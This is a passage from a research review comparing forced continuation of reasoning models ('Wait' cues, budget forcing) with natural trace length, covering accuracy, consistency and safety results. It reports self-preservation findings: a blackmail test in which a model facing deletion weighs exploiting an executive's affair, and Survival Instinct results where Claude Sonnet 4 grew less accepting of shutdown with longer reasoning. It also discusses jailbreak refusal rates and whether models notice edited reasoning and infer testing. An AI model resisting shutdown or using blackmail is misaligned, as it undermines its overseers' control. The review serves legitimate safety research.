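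A single "Wait" after correct reasoning was therefore almost harmless here. It might still do harm if an experimenter inserts it many times, or inserts it when the model has already reached a conclusion and tries to stop.

The text that accumulates under repeated forcing could also lower accuracy. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Long, but Short* by forcing two distilled R1 models to produce many additional thoughts while keeping only one of them in memory at a time. Average accuracy over five reasoning tasks stayed stable across a wide range in the number of forced thoughts. If each blocked stop did damage by itself, accuracy should have fallen here too, so some of the loss from heavy forcing probably comes from the accumulated text.

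### A cue trained for accuracy

An experimenter can train a new token to serve as the cue instead of choosing an existing word. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) did this in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*. They added a token to the vocabularies of three distilled R1 models and trained only its embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the token in the model, starting from the embedding of "Wait".

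The training questions were all mathematical. For each one, the model wrote 16 responses, and the new token replaced its first attempt to stop in each. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in a box, the format the grading software expected. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the vector to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with up to three forced continuations and a limit of 9,216 tokens. GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of GSM-8K, a set of school word problems. The critique cue was the sentence "Critique your previous step and try again".

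| Test and model size | No forcing | Critique | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum, 1.5 billion | 78.1 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K-Platinum, 7 billion | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| GSM8K-Platinum, 8 billion | 78.4 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024, 1.5 billion | 23.9 | 23.1 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
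| AIME 2024, 7 billion | 46.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| AIME 2024, 8 billion | 35.7 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 41.3 |

The learned token beat "Wait" by 3.2 to 8.9 points on the school problems and by 0.7 to 4.0 on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, neither made a clear difference in the two smaller models. Ringel and colleagues conclude that the learned token helps only where "Wait" already does, and describe AIME as a case where neither helps much. But on AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.7 points with "Wait" and 5.6 with the learned token. The standard errors are below one point, so the larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the three models clearly gained on AIME 2025.

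Part of the apparent benefit of a cue can come from formatting. When only boxed answers were accepted, the smallest model scored 66.0% on GSM8K-Platinum without forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. The table's figures include a second grader, a language model that judged answers the first grader couldn't find, and with it "Wait" raised the score. "Wait" had reduced the share of boxed answers from 83% to 77%, while the learned token, which Ringel and colleagues had trained partly for boxing, raised it to 96%. A strict grader could produce similar false losses in other forcing experiments.

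After the learned token, the models mostly began a check or a second attempt. In one example, the smallest model was asked for the weekly income of a farm that produces 252 eggs a day and sells them at $2 a dozen. It first got $7,938. After the token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the right answer, $294. Training for correct answers thus left the token with a meaning close to doubt, though its vector had started as a copy of the vector for "Wait".

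The learned token produced longer traces than the other cues, so its advantage could come from the extra tokens as well as from its meaning. Ringel and colleagues point out that it did better among responses of similar length. But the token affects response length, so responses of similar length under two cues may come from questions of different difficulty.

### Suppressing "Wait"

The reverse experiment suppresses such words in a model that is free to stop. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called NoWait, described in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They collected frequent words from 32 runs of the open model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 and made a list that includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check" and "maybe". For each model they tested, they found every token containing a listed word, excluded accidental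 matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", and gave the remaining tokens a large negative logit at every step.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after suppression, with the reduction in length in brackets. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (31%) |
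| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (29%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (14%) |

Traces got shorter in every case, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. With five runs per test, the largest change on AIME was about five answers in 150, which is well within chance. Wang and colleagues also counted a response as wrong if its reasoning hadn't finished within 32,768 tokens. Shorter traces are less likely to reach that limit, and this advantage could have hidden a small loss in the quality of the reasoning.

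Models that reason about images fared worse, losing accuracy in all eight comparisons (two models on four tests). The largest loss was 7.3 points, for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on a test where its traces shrank by 60%.

Models can still check their work under NoWait. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false root, using fewer words. The results therefore show that strong models can do mathematics about as well without the suppressed words, but not whether they could do so without checking.

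A different edit suggests that models reason less accurately when they express less doubt. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, a language model classified sentences by whether they expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, and 15.3% did so in ordinary traces. When the researchers paraphrased the trace up to some point, the share fell to 6.8% in the paraphrased part and was still only 7.6% in the model's own continuation. Of the seven edits they tried, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it kept the content of the reasoning. The model seems to have adopted the paraphrase's confident style and doubted less, whereas under NoWait it could still express doubt in other words.

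### Inserted and resampled sentences

"Wait" at a blocked stop is what Macar and colleagues call off-policy text, meaning text that the model would be unlikely to produce at that point. They compare such text with on-policy text, which they obtain by resampling. Their blackmail scenario casts a model as a company's email assistant. The model reads that an executive is about to wipe it, and that the executive is having an affair. To test how an expression of doubt affects its decision, they use the following procedure:

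1. Generate a full trace and choose a position in it.
2. Delete everything after that position and keep the earlier text.
3. Have the model write many alternative next sentences from the same earlier text.
4. Keep the sentences whose meaning is close to the one wanted, such as "I'm not sure". Software measures the closeness by comparing numerical representations of the sentences.
5. Let the model continue from the kept sentences to a final response, and record how often it resorts to blackmail.

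For a sentence $s$ placed after the earlier sentences $S_1, \dots, S_{i-1}$, the effect is

$$\Delta(s) = P(\text{blackmail} \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1}, s) - P(\text{blackmail} \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1})$$

Both probabilities come from repeated sampling, since one continuation could end either way by chance.

Resampled sentences affected the final decision much more than handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, or sentences the same model had written in a different run. In the blackmail scenario, the model carried on without acknowledging 27.6% of the sentences from its own other runs, slightly more than for handwritten sentences and more than twice the share for resampled ones. To have a large effect, a sentence therefore has to fit the text before it as well as come from the model.

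Inserted sentences often changed the next few lines. The model substantially altered its plan after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones. The two kinds of sentence differed much more in their effect on the final decision, so the model probably often returned to its old plan after a handwritten one. The direction of a change was also hard to predict. In one trace, a handwritten question about whether this was really the right approach moved the model from thinking about the executive's passcode to considering how to use the affair.

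The same sentence in the same place has the same effect whoever wrote it, so the advantage of resampled sentences must come from their wording, which refers to the reasoning just before them. "Wait" refers to nothing in particular, so the model has to generate a reason for it. This may be why the distilled model in the earlier weapon example invented a mistake to correct.

Researchers could apply the same procedure at the point where the model tries to stop thinking. They would block the end-of-thinking token without adding a cue, sample many continuations, and separate those that open with doubt from those that don't. This would show how often the model doubts that conclusion unprompted and how the doubt affects the answer.

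Inserted text sometimes has a strong effect. *Steering models by editing their chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that inserting prepared sentences throughout a trace changed behaviour more than resampling did in most of its settings. But the inserted sentences pointed to a particular conclusion, and the post used resampling only to remove unwanted phrases, not to find sentences with a chosen meaning. The two results are compatible if text that directs the model has a stronger effect than text that only expresses hesitation.

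### Whether models notice inserted text

If a model recognised that someone had edited its reasoning, it might infer that it was being tested and behave differently. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, could detect such edits. They edited half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When they didn't mention that the traces might have been edited, the models did no better than chance.

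When the models did mention it, their accuracy was usually only modestly above chance. On two of the three tests, most results weren't significantly better than guessing, even when the researchers deleted the second half of the trace. The models also did about as well on other models' traces as on their own, which suggests they were looking for oddities in the reasoning rather than recognising their own style.

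The type of edit mattered more than the model. Napa and colleagues also told models that an edit had been made and asked them to find it. On general-knowledge questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but found a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the step before.

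"Wait" is an ordinary word in these traces, so a model is unlikely to identify it as inserted. This is less certain in safety tests. Napa and colleagues cite informal experiments by Cywiński and colleagues in which models rarely remarked on edits to their reasoning, but did so more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. The strongest closed models may also be better at detecting insertions, and outside researchers can't insert text into their traces to test this.

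A model can respond to text inserted into its reasoning without reporting the insertion. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, models expressed more doubt right after most kinds of insertion, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences. After a correct step from another model was inserted, one distilled model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explained why. So even if a model says no when asked whether its trace was edited, an edit may still have affected it.

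### How far "Wait" is an instruction to doubt

"Wait" works more like a prompt to recheck than an instruction to doubt. On the school problems, the explicit critique sentence did no better than leaving the model alone, but it should have done at least as well as "Wait" if an instruction to doubt were what helped. "Hmm", which suggests hesitation without implying an error, came within a point of "Wait" on the same problems in all three models. After correct text in the middle of a trace, "Wait" changed almost nothing. *Reasoning Shift* used a much more explicit cue, a request to check everything again.

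When a model rechecks a mathematics problem, it often returns to the right answer because it can redo the calculation. It has no such calculation to settle whether to refuse a request or what to say about being shut down. The same word could therefore affect these responses more than its small effect on correct mathematics suggests, even though the model treats it only as a reason to look again.

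One of the conditions for replacing natural traces with forced ones was that the cue must not push the answer. The version of forced continuation without a cue provides a standard for this, because a single blocked stop produces what the model would have written had it happened not to stop there. Let $z$ be the trace up to a blocked stop and $y$ the final answer. A cue $c$ is neutral if

$$P(y \mid z, c) = P(y \mid z, \text{stop blocked, no cue})$$

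for every trace to which the experimenter applies it. s1's "Wait" probably fails this test, since it led to 14 more right answers on MATH-500 and nine more on GPQA Diamond than blocking without a cue. Researchers prefer "Wait" because it improves accuracy, and a cue that does so by comparison with the no-cue version can't be neutral.

An average could hide such a push, so researchers need to compare switching with and without the cue separately for each starting answer, as with random switching. They also need to compare traces with the same number of added tokens, because a cue that produces longer continuations gives the model more chances to switch.

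## Natural and imposed length compared in the same models

Researchers can measure how much forced traces differ from natural ones only by varying length in more than one way on the same model and task. Few have done so, and most of those imposed length through a prompt or an effort setting, which leaves the model to end its reasoning on its own. Three of the studies below include forced continuation.

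### Opposite slopes on one test

Muennighoff and colleagues compared several ways of controlling length in s1-32B on AIME 2024. For each method they tried up to five settings, recorded the accuracy $f(a)$ at each average trace length $a$, and averaged the slope over every pair of the $k$ settings:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$$

They give the slopes without a unit, so only the signs and relative sizes are informative.

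| Method | Source of length | Slope | Best accuracy | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | Truncation and forced continuation | 15 | 56.7% | 5 |
| Rejection sampling | Natural variation | −35 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | Prompted budget | −24 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Step limit stated in the prompt | Prompted budget | 3 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | Prompted budget | 25 | 36.7% | 2 |

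Muennighoff and colleagues used rejection sampling to limit trace length. They sampled at temperature 1 and discarded traces that exceeded the limit until every problem had one under it. They used five limits, from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. With the 16,000-token limit, the first trace was usually short enough.

Because the same 30 problems appear at every limit, the negative slope can't come from hard problems producing long traces. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it comes from differences between attempts at the same problem, with the model tending to be on the right track from the start in short traces and to make mistakes and then backtrack in long ones. They inspected one problem that the model solved under the 4,000-token limit but not under the 8,000-token limit. The model went straight to the right approach in the shorter trace and backtracked a lot in the longer one. That is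 only one problem, but the later experiments that cut long traces early and resampled them also point to early mistakes.

If this is right, the two slopes don't contradict each other, because a tight limit selects attempts that began well, while forced continuation lengthens every attempt regardless of how it began.

The positive slope only partly reflects forced continuation, however. The plotted curve for budget forcing has two settings that truncate the trace, at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and three that block two, four or six stops. If these are the five settings behind the slope, only three of the ten pairs of settings compare different amounts of forced continuation. Between two and six blocked stops, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a gain of one solved problem.

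Thirty problems are too few to estimate either slope precisely. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated 95% intervals on this test for a different comparison, between models trained on different data. A model trained on the 1,000 longest traces solved five fewer problems than s1-32B, a difference of 16.7 points, with an interval from −36.7 points to zero. A gap of five problems was therefore only just distinguishable from chance. The rejection-sampling scores all lie between roughly 22% and 42%, so the largest drop among them is about six problems. Averaging over pairs makes the slope noisier, because a gain of one problem across 500 tokens counts as much as a gain of ten across 5,000.

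The two curves also start from different baselines. Almost no trace exceeds the 16,000-token limit, so accuracy at that limit should match the model's ordinary accuracy. But rejection sampling never scored above 40%, while the unforced model scored 50% in the main results. Sampling temperature or chance could explain the gap. The slopes' opposite signs are believable because they have a good explanation, but the ratio of 15 to −35 means little.

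The results from the three prompted budgets differ from one another as much as the results from forcing and rejection sampling do. When the prompt limited the number of reasoning steps, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total length hardly changed. The slope of 25 comes from just two settings. The most useful result came when Muennighoff and colleagues enforced the stated token limit with budget forcing, which changed the slope from −24 to 13 without changing the best accuracy. So a prompted budget and an enforced one can give opposite trends in the same model on the same problems.

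### Prompted budgets and ranked samples

Gema and colleagues compared natural length with prompted budgets in nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. They never prevented a model from ending its reasoning, although they describe models in their "controlled" design as "forced to reason longer". For the Claude and open-weight models, the prompt stated a token budget, added a phrase such as "think harder", and insisted that the model use the whole budget. For the OpenAI models, they set the effort level to low, medium or high. Traces grew only modestly with the requested budget, and the plots show accuracy against actual trace length.

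The "natural" design used a prompt for step-by-step analysis with no mention of a budget. Five responses to each question were ranked by length, and each curve shows the average accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest. As with rejection sampling in s1, the responses at different points may have begun differently.

**Counting with distractors.** The simplest task lists two items the user has, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements, and asks how many items the user has. The answer is always 2. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest natural responses. This drop is far too large to be chance, since there were 500 such questions. Accuracy showed no such fall when the prompt set larger reasoning budgets.

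The drop could easily occur even if length itself does no harm. A response that treats a distractor as relevant involves more calculation, so it is longer and also more likely to be wrong. Ranking by length would then mostly sort R1's responses by whether they used the distractor. A prompted budget, by contrast, lengthens both kinds of response.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both designs, from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In one example with a 16,384-token budget, the user has "a board game and a video game", and there is a 13% probability that they are imported. The model reaches the correct answer, 2, more than once in its reasoning, but then returns to the percentages and answers 26, which is 13 times 2. It had answered correctly without reasoning. An instruction to use the whole budget may have had a similar effect here to preventing the model from stopping, since it had solved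 the problem and still had tokens to fill.

Two open models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, became more accurate with larger prompted budgets but less accurate with longer natural reasoning. These trends conflict less than they appear to, because the improvement came between no reasoning and a little reasoning, and the natural design has no data point without reasoning. Where both designs have data, accuracy stayed flat as the prompted budget grew and fell as natural length increased.

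**Predicting grades.** Gema and colleagues gave models a student's hours of study, sleep and exercise, plus a few other details, and asked for the student's grade. Without example students in the prompt, R1's predictions got worse as the reasoning budget requested in the prompt grew, but not as its natural responses got longer. On the counting task, R1 had declined only in the natural design. So neither design consistently shows more decline than the other, even for a single model.

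The traces suggest that larger budgets hurt because, with more reasoning, the models gave less weight to hours of study, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades, and more to sleep and stress. When the prompt included examples, this decline disappeared in both designs for nearly every model.

**Logic puzzles.** The designs disagreed most on 200 "zebra puzzles", in which a list of clues fixes who in a row of people has which hobby, sport, drink and so on. All nine models got worse as their natural responses got longer. With larger prompted budgets, the three Claude models and o3-mini improved overall, although the two Claude 4 models dipped at middle lengths. The other models showed no clear trend. (For R1, Gema and colleagues describe a decline in their main text, but their summary table and appendix report a noisy or flat result.)

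Gema and colleagues infer that models are more prone to overthinking when they set their own length, perhaps because a stated budget discourages aimless exploration. But the longest of five attempts at a puzzle may be the one where the model reached a contradiction and had to search for a way to resolve it. The two designs also cover somewhat different lengths, since both Claude 4 models wrote longer traces without a stated budget than with one.

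In a third design, Gema and colleagues told models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. On the puzzles, o3-mini's accuracy then fell with length, as it had in the natural design. It had risen with length when they told the model to use every token. Researchers who compare imposed with natural length could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on one sentence in the prompt.

### Second-guessing in the longest puzzle traces

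Gema and colleagues read the shortest and longest natural traces for the puzzles. In the shortest, the model worked through the constraints in order. In the longest, it tried many configurations and often second-guessed deductions it had already made.

The paper includes two attempts at the same eight-person puzzle, which asks where the supporter of the Tennessee Titans, an American football team, is standing. The clues require a squash player, someone who likes fishing and the Titans supporter to stand side by side in that order. Their correct positions are 6, 7 and 8. In the shorter trace, which is 6,205 tokens long, the model also struggles to place them at first. It then works out that the person at position 6 has a hobby but no sport yet, so that person can be the squash player, and gives the right answer.

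The longer trace takes 21,774 tokens. Two clues together establish that the ice hockey player supports the Philadelphia Eagles, but the model starts to treat this link as possibly wrong. It also considers positions 6, 7 and 8 for the sequence. In its final response it rejects them because position 6 already has a hobby and position 7 already has a sport, though neither fact conflicts with anything. It settles on positions 3, 4 and 5 and answers 5.

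This natural second-guessing resembles what models write after a continuation cue, but it came from the model's own confusion. It was therefore more likely to be justified than the doubt experimenters prompt each time they block the model from stopping.

### Stated acceptance of shutdown

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 safety tests from a set of questions written to probe risky tendencies in AI systems. One test, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about being turned off or replaced, such as how the model feels about being unplugged because a better assistant exists. The score is the share of responses that express no wish to survive.

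Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and R1's stayed at about 71% to 72%. These results all come from prompted budgets or effort settings. The appendices also report the safety tests only in the controlled design, so there is no matching result for Sonnet 4's naturally long responses. No model in this study was forced to continue past the point where it stopped on its own.

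With 953 questions, sampling error is at most about 1.6 points for each score, so chance can't explain a 13-point fall. Random answer switching probably doesn't explain it either, because that would pull scores towards 50%, whereas Sonnet 4's score fell past 50% and o3's moved away from it. Larger budgets probably shifted Sonnet 4's answers about being shut down.

The instruction to use every token may have contributed to the shift. In one printed response with a 16,384-token budget, Sonnet 4 first concludes that it is fine with being replaced if users would get better help. It then adds "However, upon deeper reflection", describes a subtle reluctance, and changes its answer. With a 1,024-token budget, it kept the first answer. In the longer response, Sonnet 4 second-guesses a conclusion it has already reached, and forced continuation acts at the same point. If Sonnet 4 rarely reopened such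 a conclusion when free to stop, its naturally long responses might show a smaller fall or none.

Gema and colleagues singled out this test because it had the clearest trend, while most of the others were flat or noisy. On tests of corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to their goals), several models gave less safe answers with some reasoning than with none, but additional reasoning made little difference. This single result shows that reasoning length can affect stated attitudes to shutdown, but not that it usually does.

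### Consistency of errors

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its errors become less predictable. Hägele and colleagues measure this with error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from inconsistency. They ask the model each question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Over a set of questions $i$,

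$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

Suppose two models are each right 50% of the time on a set of two-option questions. The first always gets the same half of the questions wrong, so its answers never vary and its error-incoherence is 0. The second gets every question wrong half the time. With squared error, bias and variance each contribute 0.5 per question, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues' main results use a logarithmic measure of error, but they found similar patterns with squared error.

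To study natural length, they collected 30 responses to each GPQA science question from Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. When they split each question's responses at their median length, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, when they split the attempts by the number of actions the model took.

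On GPQA, larger reasoning budgets (in this study, the settings that developers offer) raised accuracy, and they slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Natural length also had a much larger effect than budget. A researcher who used budgets to predict how naturally long responses behave would have wrongly expected better accuracy and more consistent errors.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more room to backtrack and correct mistakes, though they can't check this in closed models. They did show that averaging several answers from o4-mini, which is one form of error correction, reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. A naturally long response has no such benefit if it is long because the model had difficulty with the question. The 30 responses also used ten different sets of example questions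 in the prompt, so some of the difference between the halves could come from examples that both lengthened the reasoning and made the answers less consistent.

Forced continuation may be closer to natural length than to prompted budgets on this measure, since Ghosal and colleagues found that answers varied more as they inserted more cues. But Hägele and colleagues caution that inserted "Wait" tokens may not reflect natural overthinking, and the two results come from different models and measures. Even if natural and forced length both make answers less consistent in the same model, the causes could differ. Answers could vary after long natural traces because the model ran into trouble early, and after forced ones because it reopened a conclusion it had already reached.

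Hägele and colleagues also used the safety questions from Gema and colleagues' study without stated budgets, which is the closest there is to a natural-length counterpart for Survival Instinct. Errors were generally less consistent on questions that drew longer reasoning. On one question about being disconnected, which they chose because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and objecting in almost every sample. But they grouped the questions by average length instead of comparing short and long responses to the same question, so the results don't show whether Sonnet 4 objects to shutdown more often when it happens to reason for longer.

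### Studies from 2026 that add forced continuation

*When More Thinking Hurts*, by Zhou, Ling and colleagues, compares natural and forced length most directly. The researchers forced a distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters to exact lengths. Accuracy declined, but forcing itself might have caused the decline, so they also examined 312 responses that the model had made long without being forced. The table shows accuracy in each length band, followed by the ratio of right-to-wrong changes to wrong-to-right changes.

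| Length in tokens | Natural | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000–8,000 | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| 10,000–12,000 | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 47.3% | 48.2% |
| Ratio of harmful to helpful changes, above 10,000 | 1.31 | 1.42 |

The columns match closely, and *When More Thinking Hurts* concludes that overthinking also occurs naturally. If the paper's figures were sound, they would be the best evidence so far that forced traces can replace natural ones for measuring accuracy, but several of the figures conflict with one another.

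The forced accuracies fall steadily from 53.8% to 48.2%, which doesn't match the main results for the same model. In those results, forced accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% at 6,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, it was 52.5% at 6,000 tokens and 53.1% at 16,000. The table also includes a figure for natural responses of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, although the 312 natural responses are supposed to be longer than 8,000.

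A more basic problem is that the counts of answer changes don't match the reported accuracies. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on AIME, the researchers count 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, a net loss of 18 right answers, yet they report a 1.1-point rise in accuracy over the same range. The accuracies are also hard to explain, because one deterministic answer to each of 60 problems can give 36.7% or 38.3%, but not the 37.8% reported at 2,000 tokens.

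The decline in accuracy with natural length is uncertain even without these conflicts. If the 312 responses were spread evenly over the three bands above 8,000 tokens, each band's accuracy would have a standard error of about five points, as large as the fall from 52.1% to 47.3%. Harder questions in the longer bands could also cause that fall, unless every band contains the same questions. The close match between the columns is therefore weak evidence that forced traces can stand in for natural ones.

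Rodionov and colleagues placed Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems, and their results are a more believable case of agreement between natural and imposed length. Natural traces were longer and more accurate without the plays. Adding a cue to the traces that the plays had shortened moved length and accuracy in the same direction, more fully for Gemma than for Qwen.

Natural and forced length agree in the experiment with the plays but disagree in s1, probably because natural length varied for different reasons. In s1, some attempts at a problem were longer because they had gone wrong. In the experiment with the plays, the researchers changed the prompt, and some traces were longer because the model checked its work more. An added cue restores some missing checks, so the length it adds is much more like the natural length in the experiment with the plays than the natural length in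 s1.

### When the shorter trace is the imposed one

Truncation raises a similar problem at the short end of a length curve. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how models interpret words such as "some". A person who hears that some boys play usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. They measured how often a model drew the "not all" conclusion with thinking off, with thinking cut at a fixed number of tokens, and with thinking that ended naturally.

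Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 28.2 percentage points less often with natural thinking than with no thinking. When its thinking was cut at 128 tokens, it gave that reading 37.2 points more often than with no thinking. The increase was only 5.1 points at 512 tokens, and at 1,024 tokens the model gave the reading 21.8 points less often. To explain the reversal, Kou and colleagues asked for an answer at successive points in the model's natural traces. The model tended to endorse the everyday reading early on and later rejected it in favour of the literal one.

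A trace cut at 128 tokens thus captures an opinion that the model would have revised, whereas a trace that the model ended itself at 128 tokens might contain a finished argument and a different answer. The choice between readings has no single correct answer, so it resembles a judgement about a borderline request more closely than a mathematics problem does. A curve built by truncating some traces and forcing others to continue could misrepresent such a judgement at both ends, with unfinished arguments at short lengths and reopened ones at long lengths.

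### Where the methods agree

The table compares the direction in which each result changes as natural length and imposed length increase. "Prompted" includes effort settings and other budgets that the model can stop short of. Only the first, third and fourth rows involve forced continuation.

| Study | Task and models | Longer natural traces | Longer imposed traces | How length was imposed | Same direction? |
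|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | AIME 2024, s1-32B | Less accurate | More accurate | Truncation and forced continuation | No |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | AIME 2024, s1-32B | Less accurate | Depends on the prompt | Prompted | Mixed |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Olympiad problems, Gemma and Qwen | More accurate | More accurate | Forced continuation | Yes |
| *When More Thinking Hurts* | Mathematics and science, distilled R1 | Less accurate | Conflicting figures | Truncation and forced continuation | Unclear |
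| Gema and colleagues | Counting with distractors, Claude models | Less accurate | Less accurate | Prompted | Yes |
| Gema and colleagues | Counting with distractors, R1 | Less accurate | No clear change | Prompted | No |
| Gema and colleagues | Grade prediction without examples, R1 | No decline | Less accurate | Prompted | No |
| Gema and colleagues | Zebra puzzles, Claude models and o3-mini | Less accurate | More accurate | Prompted | No |
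| Gema and colleagues | Survival Instinct, Sonnet 4 | Not measured | Less accepting of shutdown | Prompted | Unknown |
| Hägele and colleagues | GPQA, accuracy | Little change | More accurate | Prompted | No |
| Hägele and colleagues | GPQA, error-incoherence, most models | Much higher | Slightly lower | Prompted | No |

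## Safety behaviour under forced continuation

Few studies have applied forced continuation to alignment-relevant behaviour. They cover refusals of harmful requests, resistance to attacks, and privacy, all in open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Forcing often made the final answers more cautious, while the traces contained more text that a safety judge would flag.

### Refusals of harmful requests

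Jiang and colleagues gave harmful requests to six distilled R1 models and varied how much they reasoned. In one condition, the models reasoned until they stopped on their own. In another, the researchers forced them to continue, as in the weapon example, up to ten times or 10,000 tokens. In a third, the researchers gave the models an empty reasoning block, so they answered without a reasoning trace.

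The table gives the percentage of safe responses with greedy decoding. StrongReject is a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies. The 250 WildJailbreak prompts are designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| Model size | StrongReject, no trace | StrongReject, natural | StrongReject, forced | WildJailbreak, no trace | WildJailbreak, natural | WildJailbreak, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
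| 1.5 billion | 95.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 48.8 | 61.2 |
| 7 billion | 99.7 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 89.2 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| 8 billion | 99.7 | 46.6 | 61.3 | 96.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| 14 billion | 99.7 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 97.6 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| 32 billion | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 98.8 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| 70 billion | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

Forced continuation raised the share of safe responses in all twelve comparisons. The gains on StrongReject were mostly large, especially in the three biggest models. On WildJailbreak, four of the six gains were between four and eight prompts out of 250, so each could be due to chance.

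If the models switched answers at random, the share of safe answers would move towards 50%. That could explain the smallest model's rise on StrongReject, but not the rises in the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, which started at or above 50%. In those models, the added text seems to have made refusal more likely.

The gain was less reliable in smaller models. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 60 StrongReject requests. Forcing raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses from 35.3% to 45.0%, but the share of requests for which all five responses were safe stayed at 15.0%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the share of requests with five safe responses rose from 33.3% to 68.3%.

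It is less clear what became safer. The judge was Llama-Guard, a classifier that agreed with human labels on 88.2% of a sample, and it gave one verdict on the trace and answer together. With greedy decoding, a forced trace matches the natural one up to the first blocked stop, so it still contains any harmful passage from the natural trace. If the judge had flagged every response with harmful text anywhere in it, forcing could have helped only where a safe trace led to an unsafe answer. When the researchers had the trace and answer judged separately, only 1.7% of natural StrongReject responses had a safe trace and an unsafe answer.

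Forcing must therefore have changed the judge's verdict on many responses that still contained the same early reasoning. In some, the model probably switched to a refusal, which is an improvement for anyone who sees only the answer. In others, the answer may have been a refusal even without forcing, and the judge may have given several thousand tokens of cautious text more weight than a harmful passage near the start. This could have happened often, since 22.4% of natural StrongReject responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Jiang and colleagues don't give separate verdicts for the forced runs, so the size of each effect is unknown.

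### Why longer natural responses were less safe

In the same study, unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This is compatible with forced continuation making responses safer, because a model can refuse in a few sentences but has to write out what the user asked for if it complies.

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests in about 300 tokens each and complies with the other 40 in about 1,500, so every short response is safe and every long one is unsafe. The experimenter then blocks the model's first attempt to stop reasoning in every run. The extra reasoning turns 20 of the 40 compliant runs into refusals and leaves the 60 original refusals unchanged. Every trace is now longer, and 80 responses are safe instead of 60. The natural long runs were long because the model had decided to comply, whereas the experimenter added the extra length in the forced runs before the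 model wrote its answer.

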